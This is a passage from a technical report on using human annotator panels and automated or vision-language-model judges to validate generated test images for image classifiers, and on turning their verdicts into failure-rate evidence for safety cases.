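The number of different annotators also matters. Suppose annotators' acceptance rates typically lie five percentage points above or below the average. The average rate of a three-person panel would have a standard error of 2.9 points, even if the panel judged a million images. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), taking individual annotators' habits into account raised the best number of annotators per item, by one error measure, from 40 to 100 on one set of ratings and from 9 to 20 on another. Giving separate batches to separate groups of annotators also added variation. A tester who buys one vote per image should therefore distribute the images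 randomly among many annotators.

All of this assumes that additional images are free. Sheng and colleagues found that labelling everything several times can pay off once each unlabelled example costs something, although they studied labels for training. Generated images do cost something. The generator tested by Weissl and colleagues needed an average of 113 seconds of computing per street scene. If the hardware costs $2 an hour, that is 6.3 cents, nearly four times the price of a five-second judgement. For an image cost $c_i$ and a judgement cost $c_j$, the number of annotators that gives the smallest error for the money is

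$$k = \sqrt{\frac{c_i}{c_j}\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{6.3}{1.7}\times\frac{0.080}{0.061}} \approx 2.2.$$

Two annotators per image would be about right under these assumptions. If the tester already has thousands of unjudged candidate failures, one is better.

### Calling a third annotator only when two disagree

A tester can save judgements by asking two randomly chosen panel members about each image and calling on the third only if they differ. Every majority verdict stays the same, because two matching votes already form a majority of three. The 152 images with unanimous votes never need a third answer. On the other 48, the first two answers differ two times out of three, so an average of 32 images need one. This reduces the total from 600 judgements to an average of 432.

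If the rule requires unanimity, the tester can ask one person at a time and stop at the first vote for "anything else", which takes 516 judgements on average.

For 200 images, using the third annotator only when the first two disagree saves 168 judgements, worth just $2.80, and makes 16 of the 48 split images look unanimous. With specialists who earn $60 an hour and need 30 seconds per image, the same rule would save $84, and the saving grows with the number of images. The third annotator should also receive some undisputed images, or they will soon notice that every image is difficult. To measure agreement fairly, the tester also needs a random set of images that all three people judge.

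The rule can also send disagreements to an expert. The table below uses the error rates estimated from the votes and assumes that annotators err independently and the expert is always right. Its costs are based on five seconds per judgement at $12 an hour and 30 seconds per expert review at $60 an hour.

| Procedure | Judgements | Expert reviews | Cost | Expected wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
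| Three annotators, majority | 600 | 0 | $10.00 | 10 |
| Two annotators, third if they differ | 432 | 0 | $7.20 | 10 |
| Two annotators, expert if they differ | 400 | 32 | $22.67 | 4 |
| Three annotators, expert if any differ | 600 | 48 | $34.00 | 1 |

The last procedure costs $11 more than the one above it and gives about three fewer wrong verdicts, which seems worth it for a pedestrian detector. None of the four procedures would catch a foggy lamppost that every annotator misjudges, so the budget above has the expert review 30 unanimous images as well as the 48 split ones.

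A more elaborate rule is to stop collecting labels for an image once the estimated confidence in its label is high enough. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) tested this with simulated annotators and reports that it labelled about 50% more images for the same money, or about 23% more when the annotators were less reliable.

Liao and colleagues tried to predict which answers would be wasted. Their program estimated the chance that an annotator would disagree with the eventual majority on a given picture. It cancelled the assignment if that chance was high and at least three earlier votes were nearly unanimous. In a simulation on the company's records, this removed over 35% of the answers and left more than 99.9% of the majority labels unchanged.

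But the program treats the majority as correct and removes the people most likely to disagree with it. That may be acceptable for labelling a million ordinary pictures. In a test of generated images, the one person who disagrees may be the only one who noticed that a supposed pedestrian is a signpost, so testers should be reluctant to save money this way.

### How many images it takes to compare two generators

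Suppose a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two generators at the usual 5% significance level. If their true shares of genuine failures are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of images needed from each is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

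| True shares | Images per generator |
|---|---|
| 85% and 80% | 902 |
| 85% and 75% | 247 |
| 85% and 65% | 70 |
| 80% and 40% | 20 |

A study with 20 images per condition can therefore detect only very large differences. The 50-point gap between HyNeA and Mimicry is large enough, but a study of this size could easily miss the difference between a method that keeps 80% of its labels and one that keeps 60%. Detecting that difference reliably takes 79 images per condition.

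Some comparisons from earlier sections look weaker given how many images they would need. Merabishvili and colleagues used 25 images per setting, which is just enough to separate acceptance rates of 44% and 80%, but separating 80% from 68% would take 206 per setting. In the study by Riccio and Tonella, DeepXplore produced about 41 genuine failures on house numbers against DLFuzz's 35. Confirming that lead would take more than 1,000 images from each tool, so their order could easily be due to chance.

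The formula assumes that every image is an independent sample. If a generator makes five images from each of 40 starting pictures and the verdicts within each group have a correlation of 0.3, the 200 images are worth only

$$\frac{200}{1+(5-1)\times 0.3} \approx 91$$

independent ones, and the margin of error around 85% grows from about five points to more than seven. Using more starting pictures and fewer variations of each avoids much of this loss. When both generators can start from the same pictures, the tester can compare their results pair by pair, which often needs fewer images because some pictures are difficult for both.

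To compare shares of 85% and 75%, a tester would need 494 images in total. If annotators disagreed as often as in the running example, the rule with two annotators and an occasional third would require about 1,070 judgements. These would take an hour and a half of paid work and cost about $18 before fees and preparation. Generating the images would take more than 15 hours at 113 seconds each.

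## Automated validators and vision-language models as substitute judges

The 600 judgements on the street images cost about $10 before fees, so replacing the panel would save almost nothing. But when a generator runs for weeks and produces tens of thousands of candidate failures, a tester may want an automated validator, software that predicts whether people would find an image valid. Most validators don't check whether the image has kept its label, so even one that predicted validity perfectly would have passed SINVAD's many house numbers that had turned into other digits.

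### What the different validators measure

The oldest group relies on reconstruction error. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and redraws it from that list. When trained on the same pictures as the classifier, it redraws similar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly. DAIV and SelfOracle both reject an image when the difference between the redrawn version and the original exceeds a limit. DAIV sets the limit at the value that best separates ordinary training pictures from foreign ones, such as photographs of clothing when the task is reading digits. SelfOracle uses only ordinary pictures and sets the limit by how many of them it may wrongly reject, for instance one in 10,000.

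Another group measures distance. DeepSVDD uses a network $\varphi$ that turns each image $x$ into a list of numbers, and trains it so that ordinary images land close to a centre $c$. It accepts an image if

$$\lVert \varphi(x) - c \rVert \le r,$$

where $r$ is the radius of a sphere that encloses most of the training images. DeepKNN measures the distance to the 50th or 100th nearest training image instead. PixelCNN++ works with probabilities. It estimates how likely each pixel is given the pixels before it, and rejects images whose total probability is low.

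All of these methods measure how much an image resembles the training data, whereas people judge what it shows. *Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues) compared four of them with human verdicts on handwritten digits and road scenes. Average accuracy ranged from 49% to 77%, and the errors included both wrong rejections and wrong acceptances. PixelCNN++ rejected all 100 digits from DLFuzz, although people accepted 92 of them. SINVAD's 100 road scenes were so blurred that people rejected every one, but DAIV and DeepSVDD accepted them all.

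Three other approaches come closer to the question human judges answer. A program can compare one important part of the scene, such as the road, before and after the change. A neural network can learn from human verdicts. Or a tester can ask a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, whether the image is valid.

### DeepNaqqal and its six competitors

In *DEEPNAQQAL*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues trained a validator on human verdicts and compared it with six others. They used the 500 handwritten digits and 500 house numbers that Riccio and Tonella's annotators had judged. For photographs, they generated 480 new images, 120 from each of four generators, and had 96 people judge them in the same way, with two people per image.

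DeepNaqqal starts from VGG16, a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The researchers froze the layers that extract visual features and trained only a new final part that classifies images as valid or invalid. They used 70% of the images for training and 30% for testing. Because some generators had produced few invalid images, the researchers added slightly rotated, cropped or recoloured copies to the training set. They kept a copy only if the classifier under test also misclassified it, so that the validator would learn from the kind of image it would later judge.

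The table shows the percentage of human verdicts that each validator matched. The last row, calculated from Riccio and Tonella's counts, gives the accuracy of a program that accepts every image.

| Validator | Digits | House numbers | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal | 98.0 | 85.9 | 96.1 |
| DAIV | 67.7 | 70.1 | 94.7 |
| SelfOracle | 83.4 | 75.9 | 93.9 |
| DeepSVDD | 82.6 | 79.2 | 68.4 |
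| LLaVA | 66.7 | 61.0 | 86.7 |
| GPT-4o | 77.7 | 68.2 | 89.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.2 | 75.2 | 92.2 |
| Accept every image | 96 | 81 | not known |

DeepNaqqal did best on all three tasks, but its lead is less impressive when compared with the last row. People accepted 96% of the digits they agreed on, so accepting every digit would have beaten every validator except DeepNaqqal, which scored only two points higher. On house numbers, DeepNaqqal scored five points higher than accepting everything.

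DeepNaqqal did worse on images from generators it had not been trained on. When Maryam and colleagues left one generator out of the training data and tested on its images, average accuracy was 96.0% for digits, 81.9% for house numbers and 92.9% for photographs. Accepting every image would have scored 95.9% on digits and 80.9% on house numbers. DeepNaqqal did reject many invalid images from DeepJanus, which had the most, and scored 74% on that generator's house numbers, where accepting every image would have scored 61%. But it lost that advantage by rejecting valid images from DLFuzz and SINVAD. A single accuracy figure hides this trade-off, so testers should look at false acceptances and false dismissals separately.

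Labelling a few images from the generator in use seems to help a lot. Training only on DeepJanus images, about 53 before copies were added, gave 94% accuracy on DeepJanus's other house-number images.

The researchers also removed every image on which the two annotators had disagreed. For house numbers that was 134 of 500, or 27%. Nobody knows how DeepNaqqal performs on these images, where a tester would most like help. If it were right on half of them, its accuracy on house numbers would fall from 86% to 76%. Its accuracy on other classes is also unknown, because every digit in the data was meant to be a "5" and every photograph a pizza.

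GPT-5.1 did worst on DLFuzz's digits. Human annotators agreed on 99 of these images and accepted all of them, but the model matched their judgment on only 26%. DLFuzz adds visible noise but leaves the digit readable. The prompt asked whether an image was a plausible member of its domain, and the model may have rejected images because of the noise. If so, it confused realism with validity, as people do when the question is vague.

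### Comparing the road before and after

In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) needed a validator for a lane-keeping system. They used diffusion models to change the weather, season or surroundings in images from a driving simulator. The road had to keep its shape, because otherwise the correct steering would change too.

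Their validator runs a segmentation network on the original and altered images to mark every pixel as road or background. It scores how well the two road masks match, from 0 to 1, and accepts the altered image if the score is at least 0.9. The researchers chose this deliberately strict threshold after comparing 150 simulator images of straight roads, left turns and right turns.

To check the validator, the researchers selected 108 pairs of original and altered images, half of which the validator had accepted. Participants judged whether both images in each pair showed the same road. The researchers counted a pair as decided if at least two thirds of the participants agreed, which happened for 87 pairs.

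| Validator's verdict | People: same road | People: different road | No two-thirds majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted (54) | 48 | 3 | 3 |
| Rejected (54) | 16 | 20 | 18 |

The paper reports false acceptances as 3%, or three of the 87 pairs that people decided. For a tester who uses only accepted images, the more relevant figure is 6%, because the validator accepted only 51 of those pairs. It rejected the other 36, and 16 of those rejections (44%) were false. False rejections matter little when the generator can make another image, but they could bias the test if the validator mostly rejects night scenes or fog.

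The last column follows from the other figures by subtraction. The validator had rejected 18 of the 21 pairs on which people reached no verdict. Its strict limit therefore removes many contested images as well as clearly bad ones, which suits a test that needs only clean cases.

The road comparison covers only the road. The editing method that revealed the most driving errors also produced the images people rated least realistic, and Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of realism may have caused some of those errors. Using the same idea for the pedestrian images would be circular, because the validator would need a network that reliably finds pedestrians in generated images, and a tester who had one would have little need for the panel.

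### HiL-TV's loop

A validator doesn't have to decide every image. HiL-TV, the tool that Ghobari and colleagues built for the power-line images, passes the uncertain ones to a person. It compares each altered image with its original on 13 measures, including the difference between their pixels, the similarity of their textures, and the visual information fidelity that Hu and colleagues used. A simple classifier learns from these 13 numbers which alterations people accept. The loop has four steps:

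1. People judge a random part of the images, for example 10%, and the program trains the classifier on their verdicts.
2. The classifier predicts a verdict for every remaining image. The program accepts each prediction whose confidence is above a limit, such as 80% or 95%.
3. A person judges a random batch of the images that are left.
4. The program retrains the classifier on all verdicts so far, including its own, and returns to step 2 until no images remain.

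The researchers ran 720 combinations of settings on each of two data sets, the power-line set and a set of 1,574 small public photographs from the work of Hu and colleagues. In the second set, an altered picture counted as valid if people gave it the same answer, "car" or "not car", as its original. The table shows the combinations that needed the least human work for two accuracy targets. Its last column is calculated from the other two and excludes the images that people judged.

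| Data | Overall accuracy | Judged by people | Accuracy of the software's own verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power lines | 96% | 19.5% | 95.0% |
| Power lines | 99% | 43.0% | 98.2% |
| Public photographs | 96% | 48.8% | 92.2% |
| Public photographs | 99% | 82.1% | 94.4% |

The company was willing to have people judge up to 40% of the images for 96% accuracy and 60% for 99%. The results met both limits on the power-line images and neither on the public photographs, probably because the 13 measures are much less informative about the public photographs, which are only 32 pixels wide. The best single measure correlated at 0.78 with the human verdicts on the power-line images but at only 0.28 on the public photographs.

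These figures are probably optimistic. The program looked up recorded verdicts instead of asking a person, so every "human" answer was correct by definition, whereas a real annotator who receives mainly difficult images will make more mistakes than usual. The power-line data also excluded the images on which the two annotators had disagreed. And the researchers picked the best of 720 combinations after seeing the results, which a tester with new images cannot do.

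A more basic weakness of the loop is that nobody reviews the classifier's confident predictions before the program uses them as training data. If the classifier is confidently wrong about one kind of image, each round of training can reinforce the mistake. Having a person check a small random sample of these predictions would reveal such mistakes.

### Newer vision-language models

Results from 2026 suggest that models newer than LLaVA, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 can do considerably better on some questions about generated images. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), three people answered each of 365 questions about pictures from five image generators. The automatic judge matched the majority answer on 348 questions (95.3%).

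That result depended on how the judge worked. When asked directly, a vision-language model agreed with people on only 68.4% of 117 questions that required specific evidence from the picture. Agreement was 91.5% when the procedure first tied the answer to evidence in the image. A tester could do the same by having the model mark the pedestrian's position before it answers, just as the annotators click on the person they saw.

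The choice of model also matters. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) compared four model judges with 2,400 human verdicts about generated images. All four received the same images, but Cohen's kappa between model and human verdicts ranged from 0.47 for the worst judge to 0.81 for the best.

*DifFRACT* (2026), which altered the inner workings of image generators, provides the most relevant warning for label preservation. In one experiment the alterations turned baseball bats into stick-like objects. Annotators no longer recognised a bat in 114 of the pictures, but a Qwen3.6 model given the same instructions labelled 53 of those as a clear bat. The annotators judged that the alteration had removed the bat's identity in 87.5% of the pictures, while the model put the figure at only 37.5%. In the other four experiments that had three annotators, the model agreed with a person about as often as two people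 agreed with each other. A model can therefore agree well with people on average and still make large errors on the question that decides whether a failure is genuine.

General models may also lack the knowledge needed to judge specialist images. Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026) used one to judge edited satellite images in *RS-RIE-Bench*, but because the task requires knowledge of geography and sensors, they warn against treating its verdicts as ground truth. They checked them against other models' verdicts and had experts review a sample. The same caution would apply to images of cracked insulators.

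### Testing whether a model can stand in for an annotator

A model's agreement with the majority is hard to interpret on its own, because individual human annotators also disagree with the majority. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) therefore compares the model with each annotator. The test needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

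For the pedestrian images, the tester would first leave out Carla. On each image, the model scores the share of the remaining annotators, Anna and Ben, who gave the same answer as the model. Carla gets a score in the same way. Let $\rho_f$ be the share of images on which the model scores at least as high as Carla, and $\rho_h$ the share on which Carla scores at least as high as the model. Ties count towards both. A statistical test then checks whether

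$$\rho_f > \rho_h - \varepsilon.$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ accounts for the model being cheaper than human annotators. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd annotators, 0.15 for trained ones and 0.2 for experts. The tester repeats the test for Anna and Ben and corrects for multiple testing. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

This basic version is too easy to pass when one answer dominates, as it does in tests of generated images. If the dissenting votes in the running example are spread evenly over the three annotators, a program that always answers "pedestrian" beats each annotator on 10 of the 200 images, loses on 12 and ties on the rest. That makes $\rho_f$ 94% and $\rho_h$ 95%, so with an allowance of 0.1 the program passes comfortably against all three. Calderon and colleagues offer a variant for unbalanced answers, which a tester would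 need here.

A newer test avoids this trap. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, measure what happens to the panel's agreement when the model replaces one member. For each image the program draws three human answers and swaps a random one for the model's. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the human panel, $R_h$, and for the mixed panel, $R_m$, and repeats this on many random resamples of the images. The model passes if

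$$R_m - R_h + 0.1\,(1 - R_h) > 0$$

in about 95% of the resamples. The last term lets disagreement grow by up to a tenth. In the running example alpha is 0.43, so the mixed panel may lose 0.06. Swapping in the program that always answers "pedestrian" would reduce alpha to about 0.17, and it would fail clearly. The test also works when different people judge different images, which the older one doesn't allow.

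Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 collections of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 cases with the default prompt and in 95 with the best prompt for each model. CIFAR-10H, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, has known correct labels, so the researchers could use it to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person (94%) passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

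A recent model was not always a good substitute for a human judge. On the same photographs and with the default prompt, replacing one person with Gemini 3.7 Flash raised alpha from 0.88 to 0.90, but using GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.74, below the result for the much smaller Gemma 3 12B.

About 100 items were often enough, though questions with only two possible answers need more. The researchers advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2, because even random answers can pass when agreement is that low. The tester should also run it separately for each question. In the older study, models judged the colours in photographs of skin lesions well but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

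A model that passes can replace one of the three people on the panel. Passing doesn't justify replacing all three with runs of the same model, since those runs would tend to repeat each other's mistakes.

### Correcting a large machine count with a small human sample

A model that fails such a test can still be useful for estimating a rate. Suppose the generator makes another 5,000 candidate failures and a vision-language model accepts 90% of them. The margin of error is less than one percentage point, but this accounts only for sampling error, and the model may also accept images it should reject.

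The tester can measure the leniency on the 200 images that the panel has already judged, provided both sets come from the same generator with the same settings. Say the verdicts compare as follows:

| | Model accepts | Model dismisses |
|---|---|---|
| Panel accepts | 166 | 4 |
| Panel dismisses | 18 | 12 |

The panel accepted 85% of these images and the model accepted 92%, so the model's rate was seven points too high. Subtracting seven points from 90% gives 83%. This correction is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, which *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced along with a way to calculate a valid confidence interval. Here the margin of error is 4.6 points, compared with 4.9 for the panel's 200 verdicts alone.

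The gain is small because the correction itself rests on only 200 images. A tuned version gives the model less influence when it is unreliable. In the form used by *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), with $g$ for the model's verdict and $Z$ for the panel's (each 1 for accept and 0 for dismiss), the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \lambda\,\bar g_{5000} + \left(\bar Z_{200} - \lambda\,\bar g_{200}\right).$$

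Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the simple correction, and $\lambda = 0$ leaves the model out. The best value in this example is about 0.63, which gives an estimate of 84% and a margin of 4.3 points. The formula is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, however biased the model is.

According to a rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), using a model as a judge reduces the number of human verdicts needed by a fraction of roughly $R^2$, the squared correlation between the model's verdicts and the panel's. The model above matches the panel on 89% of images, but its $R^2$ is only 0.25, so it saves about a quarter of the human work. If it disagreed with the panel on just six images, accepting four that the panel rejected and rejecting two that the panel accepted, $R^2$ would be 0.77 and the margin would shrink to 2.5 points.

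The correction needs extra care if the tester trained the validator on the same human verdicts, as with DeepNaqqal or HiL-TV. A network usually does better on images it was trained on, so its errors would look too small. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic, 2023) addresses this with a method that uses the human-labelled data for both training and correction. The usual way is to split the data into parts and compare the human verdicts in each part with predictions from a network trained on the other parts.

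The human sample doesn't have to be uniform. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) describes a method that chooses images with probabilities based on the model's uncertainty. A tester might have people judge every uncertain image and a random 5% of the confident ones, then count each sampled confident image 20 times. HiL-TV's loop can't currently support this kind of weighted estimate because it never sends confident images to a person.

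Prediction-powered inference corrects the total but doesn't identify which of the 5,000 verdicts are wrong. It also treats the panel's labels as correct, so a lamppost that all three annotators mistake for a pedestrian still counts as one.

### When the judge shares weaknesses with the classifier or the generator

The greatest danger is that the judge fails on the same images as the system under test. Suppose 170 candidate failures are genuine, 60 of them at night, and a vision-language model misses 5% of the daylight pedestrians but half of those at night, because dark figures are hard for it too. It would dismiss about 36 genuine failures, 30 of them at night. The tester would then report only half of the night failures, which would make the classifier look safer at night than it is.

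A generator keeps only images on which one network has already failed, and a judge with similar training may be unusually likely to misjudge them. Testing the judge on ordinary photographs wouldn't reveal this weakness. The tester therefore has to compare the judge's answers with people's on these candidate failures, separately for night, fog and other conditions that matter.

In the DeepNaqqal study, the validator used feature layers from VGG16, which was also the classifier under test for photographs. The validator still agreed with people on 96% of the photographs, but it only had to decide whether a picture showed any object, which is much easier than deciding which one. A validator built this way to check whether images keep their labels could make the same mistakes as the classifier.

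A judge can also share weaknesses with the generator. SINVAD often generates images with a variational autoencoder, and DAIV uses one to check them. These networks tend to produce blurred images and to reconstruct blurred images easily, which may explain why DAIV accepted all of SINVAD's ruined road scenes. But DeepSVDD, which has no such network, accepted them too, so this can't be the whole explanation.

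Building the validator into the search creates a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues added validators to several generators, and the share of images that people accepted rose by up to ten percentage points. But the search returns only images that its validator accepts, including any that it accepts by mistake, so the same validator can't also measure the result. With DAIV built into one version of DeepXplore, DAIV accepted every digit, while people accepted 83%.

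Using a second judge from another developer is a sensible precaution. *VRIQ* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to judge descriptions of pictures and added Claude Opus 4.8 because GPT-5.2 had also drafted the reference descriptions. But agreement between models is weak evidence that both are right. In *GenOlympiad*, every pair of the three judges agreed on more than 96% of the questions, slightly more often than the automatic judge agreed with people.

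People therefore still need to check a random sample of the judge's verdicts, including the dismissals, which nobody would otherwise look at again. If the judge dismisses 1,000 images and a panel finds no genuine failures in a random sample of 100 of them, up to about 3% of the dismissed images, or about 30, could still be genuine failures at 95% confidence.

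## When a panel's verdict can count as safety evidence

A developer can use the 170 accepted failures to improve the pedestrian classifier without proving anything, but has to convince a regulator or a car maker that the classifier is safe enough to put in a car. The usual way is to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Operators of railways and nuclear power stations have written safety cases for decades.

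A safety case breaks a broad claim into narrower ones that evidence can support directly. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, gives the example of software that detects stop signs. Engineers start with the number of stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. From this they work out that the software must detect a sign in 95% of the video frames recorded within 80 metres of it, and they translate that requirement into a minimum score on labelled test images. If the labels on those images are wrong, the score no longer supports the claims about the detection rate or the number of missed signs.

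A panel's verdicts can support a claim that a particular failure is genuine, that the failure rate is below some limit, or that the test images cover the conditions in which the system will operate. A panel that is good enough for one of these claims may be useless for another, because different mistakes matter for each.

### The dangerous mistake depends on the claim

A classifier passes a generated image when its answer matches the label the generator intended, whether or not the image really shows that. The panel can therefore make mistakes about passes as well as failures:

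| Panel's mistake | The classifier failed on the image | The classifier passed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts an image that shows no pedestrian | Engineers look for a fault that the image never revealed | An empty test counts as evidence of safety |
| Dismisses an image that shows a pedestrian | A real fault stays hidden | Good evidence goes to waste |

Two of these mistakes make the classifier look safer than it is. A panel that dismisses a genuine failure hides a fault that may later injure someone. And if the panel accepts a grey smear as a pedestrian in heavy rain, and the classifier happened to answer "pedestrian", the test report wrongly includes a success in heavy rain.

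Requiring unanimity to confirm a failure favours the system, even though it looks strict. In the running example it accepts 140 failures, while the model with equally good annotators estimates that there are about 162. Brown and colleagues had good reason to require unanimity in their contest, because the attackers had to prove that a defence was broken. In a safety case the developer has to prove that the system is safe, so a failure shouldn't be discarded because one annotator in three overlooked the pedestrian.

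For images that the classifier passed, requiring unanimity is the cautious rule, because it counts only those in which all three annotators saw a pedestrian. A tester who wants a deliberately pessimistic figure can combine this rule with counting a failure if at least one annotator saw a pedestrian (188 of the 200 images). The result is too harsh to serve as an estimate, but a system that still meets its target has a strong case, unless all three annotators overlooked the same pedestrians.

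### Judging only the failures cannot give a failure rate

A failure rate is the number of genuine failures divided by the number of fair tests, and so far the panel has judged only failures. Suppose that the 200 candidate failures came from 10,000 images that the generator produced at random, and that the 170 accepted ones are all genuine. The classifier passed the other 9,800. If a random sample shows that 80% of these passes are valid and still show a pedestrian, the failure rate is

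$$\frac{170}{170 + 0.80 \times 9{,}800} = \frac{170}{8{,}010} = 2.1\%.$$

Dividing by all 10,000 images would give 1.7%, which is too low because 1,990 of the images (1,960 passes and 30 dismissed failures) did not test whether the classifier can detect a pedestrian. Some of the 1,960 passes may be false alarms, where the image shows an empty street and the classifier answered "pedestrian". The tester should count these separately.

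Without the sample, the tester can't narrow the rate down. It would be 1.7% if every pass showed a pedestrian, 3.4% if half of them did and 8% if a fifth did. Medical researchers face the same problem when they know the true condition of only some patients. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in medical scans, calls it verification bias.

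The sample doesn't have to be large. If the panel judges 400 of the passes and accepts 320, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 1.8% to 2.5%. Most of the interval's width comes from the limited number of failures, so judging more passes would hardly narrow it. Having three annotators judge the 400 images costs about $20 before fees, at the rates used earlier.

An overall rate can still hide poor results in the conditions that matter most. The table uses invented numbers to divide the same 10,000 images by weather. The panel accepts 92% of the passes in clear weather but only 29% of those in heavy rain, because the generator often ruins the image when it adds rain.

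| Weather | Images generated | Genuine failures | Passes that show a pedestrian | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 8,000 | 50 | 7,305 | 0.7% |
| Heavy rain | 2,000 | 120 | 539 | 18.2% |

A tester who divided the 120 failures by all 2,000 rainy images would report 6%, a third of the true figure. The panel therefore needs to judge a separate sample of passes for each condition.

These rates apply to the generator's images, not to what a car's camera records. If heavy rain accounts for 3% of driving, weighting the two rates accordingly gives 1.2% instead of 2.1%. Even that figure is reliable only if the generated rain is as difficult for the classifier as real rain, which the panel cannot establish by looking at the images.

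A rate per image is also different from a rate per pedestrian. Hawkins explains that a vehicle approaching a stop sign records many frames of it, and engineers have to decide how many detections are enough for a safe response. Missing 2% of frames would be harmless if the misses were scattered, but consecutive frames look alike, so a classifier that misses a pedestrian in one frame may well miss the same person in the next.

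Sometimes the classifier passes every image. If it fails on none of $n$ randomly generated images that people have confirmed as fair tests, the highest failure rate $r$ compatible with this at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 such images. With so few failures, a single wrong dismissal can change the result. If the classifier failed once and the panel wrongly dismissed that image, the calculated limit would be 0.10% when it should be 0.16%.

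### Failures from a directed search give no rate at all

The calculation above requires images produced at random, whereas most test generators search for failures. The latent-space search by Maryam and colleagues altered its images for up to 250 rounds. If it had stopped after ten, it would probably have found fewer failures, although the classifier would have been just as reliable. The share of starting points that lead to a failure therefore depends on how long the search runs as well as on the classifier.

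Suppose a classifier fails on one image in 100,000. A random sample of 10,000 images has a 90% chance of containing no failures, but a search guided by the classifier's scores might find one from most of its starting points. Both results would be correct, because the search shows that failures exist and what they look like, and the random sample shows that they are rare.

The FDA makes a similar distinction. Developers may add cases that doctors find difficult, such as scans with small polyps, as long as they account for the bias this introduces. But the agency advises against selecting cases based on how the device performs on them, which is how a directed search selects them.

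A search for failures could be used to estimate the failure rate if it recorded the probability of selecting each image, because the tester could then give less weight to the images the search favoured. Searches don't usually record these probabilities, and calculating them afterwards is rarely practical. A search that finds no failures doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate either, because a better search might have found some.

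### Carrying the panel's errors into the claim

So far the calculations have treated the panel's verdicts as correct. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and it works equally well for panels. Let $s$ be the share of genuine failures that the panel accepts and $d$ the share of all other candidate failures that it dismisses. If a share $\theta$ of the candidates is genuine, the panel will accept a share

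$$a = s\,\theta + (1-d)(1-\theta).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{a+d-1}{s+d-1}.$$

In the running example the majority accepts 85% of the candidate failures. If the panel accepts 97% of genuine failures and dismisses 90% of the rest, the corrected share is

$$\frac{0.85+0.90-1}{0.97+0.90-1} = \frac{0.75}{0.87} = 86\%,$$

or about 172 images. The correction is small because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out, with about five false dismissals and three false acceptances.

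The tester must estimate $s$ and $d$ from gold images, which adds uncertainty. With 100 gold images of each kind, the margin of error for the generator's share of genuine failures grows from five percentage points to about seven.

More seriously, the panel may be worse at judging failures than ordinary images. Distant or badly lit pedestrians are hard for both classifiers and people to recognise. If the panel accepted only 85% of the genuine failures in the example, the formula would give 0.75/0.75 = 1, meaning that all 200 candidates were genuine. If the panel still recognised 97% of the pedestrians among the passes, the overall failure rate would rise from 2.1% to 2.5%. The gold images used for this correction therefore need to resemble the candidate failures.

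If the panel makes no mistakes on the gold images, the formula for a classifier with no failures in testing also gives a limit on the panel's error rate. With 300 gold images, that limit is about 1% at 95% confidence. It applies to the average over both kinds of error, missing a pedestrian and reporting one that isn't there. If 150 of the images show a pedestrian and 150 don't, the limit for each kind is about 2%.

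Requiring a perfect score would exclude many good panels, since one with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of judging 300 images without a mistake. The tester could allow one error, which raises the limit to 1.6%.

The limit applies only if the gold images are representative of those in the test. The difficult gold images described earlier, such as mannequins and foggy lampposts, show whether annotators understand the rules, but a set made up entirely of such cases would exaggerate the panel's error rate. A set of crisp daylight photographs would greatly understate it. A safety case therefore needs a difficult set to qualify the annotators and a representative one to measure their errors.

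### Which conditions the test images really cover

To claim coverage, a developer first needs a list of conditions. Hawkins divides rain, fog, glare, ambient light, sign obstruction and sign damage into three or four levels each, and requires images for every viable combination. Multiplying the levels gives 1,728 combinations, though some will be impossible.

Hu and colleagues started from CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,470 things that can go wrong for computer vision. They considered 954 entries relevant to safety and to changes in a single image. Their experiment covered eight kinds of change, each matching one entry. That was enough to test their method, but a developer who used the same eight would have to explain why the remaining entries didn't matter.

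The panel must find out how many images in each combination of conditions are fair tests. Suppose the classifier passes all 20 images of pedestrians in fog at night. If all 20 show a pedestrian, the failure rate under those conditions is at most 14% with 95% confidence. If only five do, the upper limit is 45%, and the developer knows little about how the classifier performs in fog at night.

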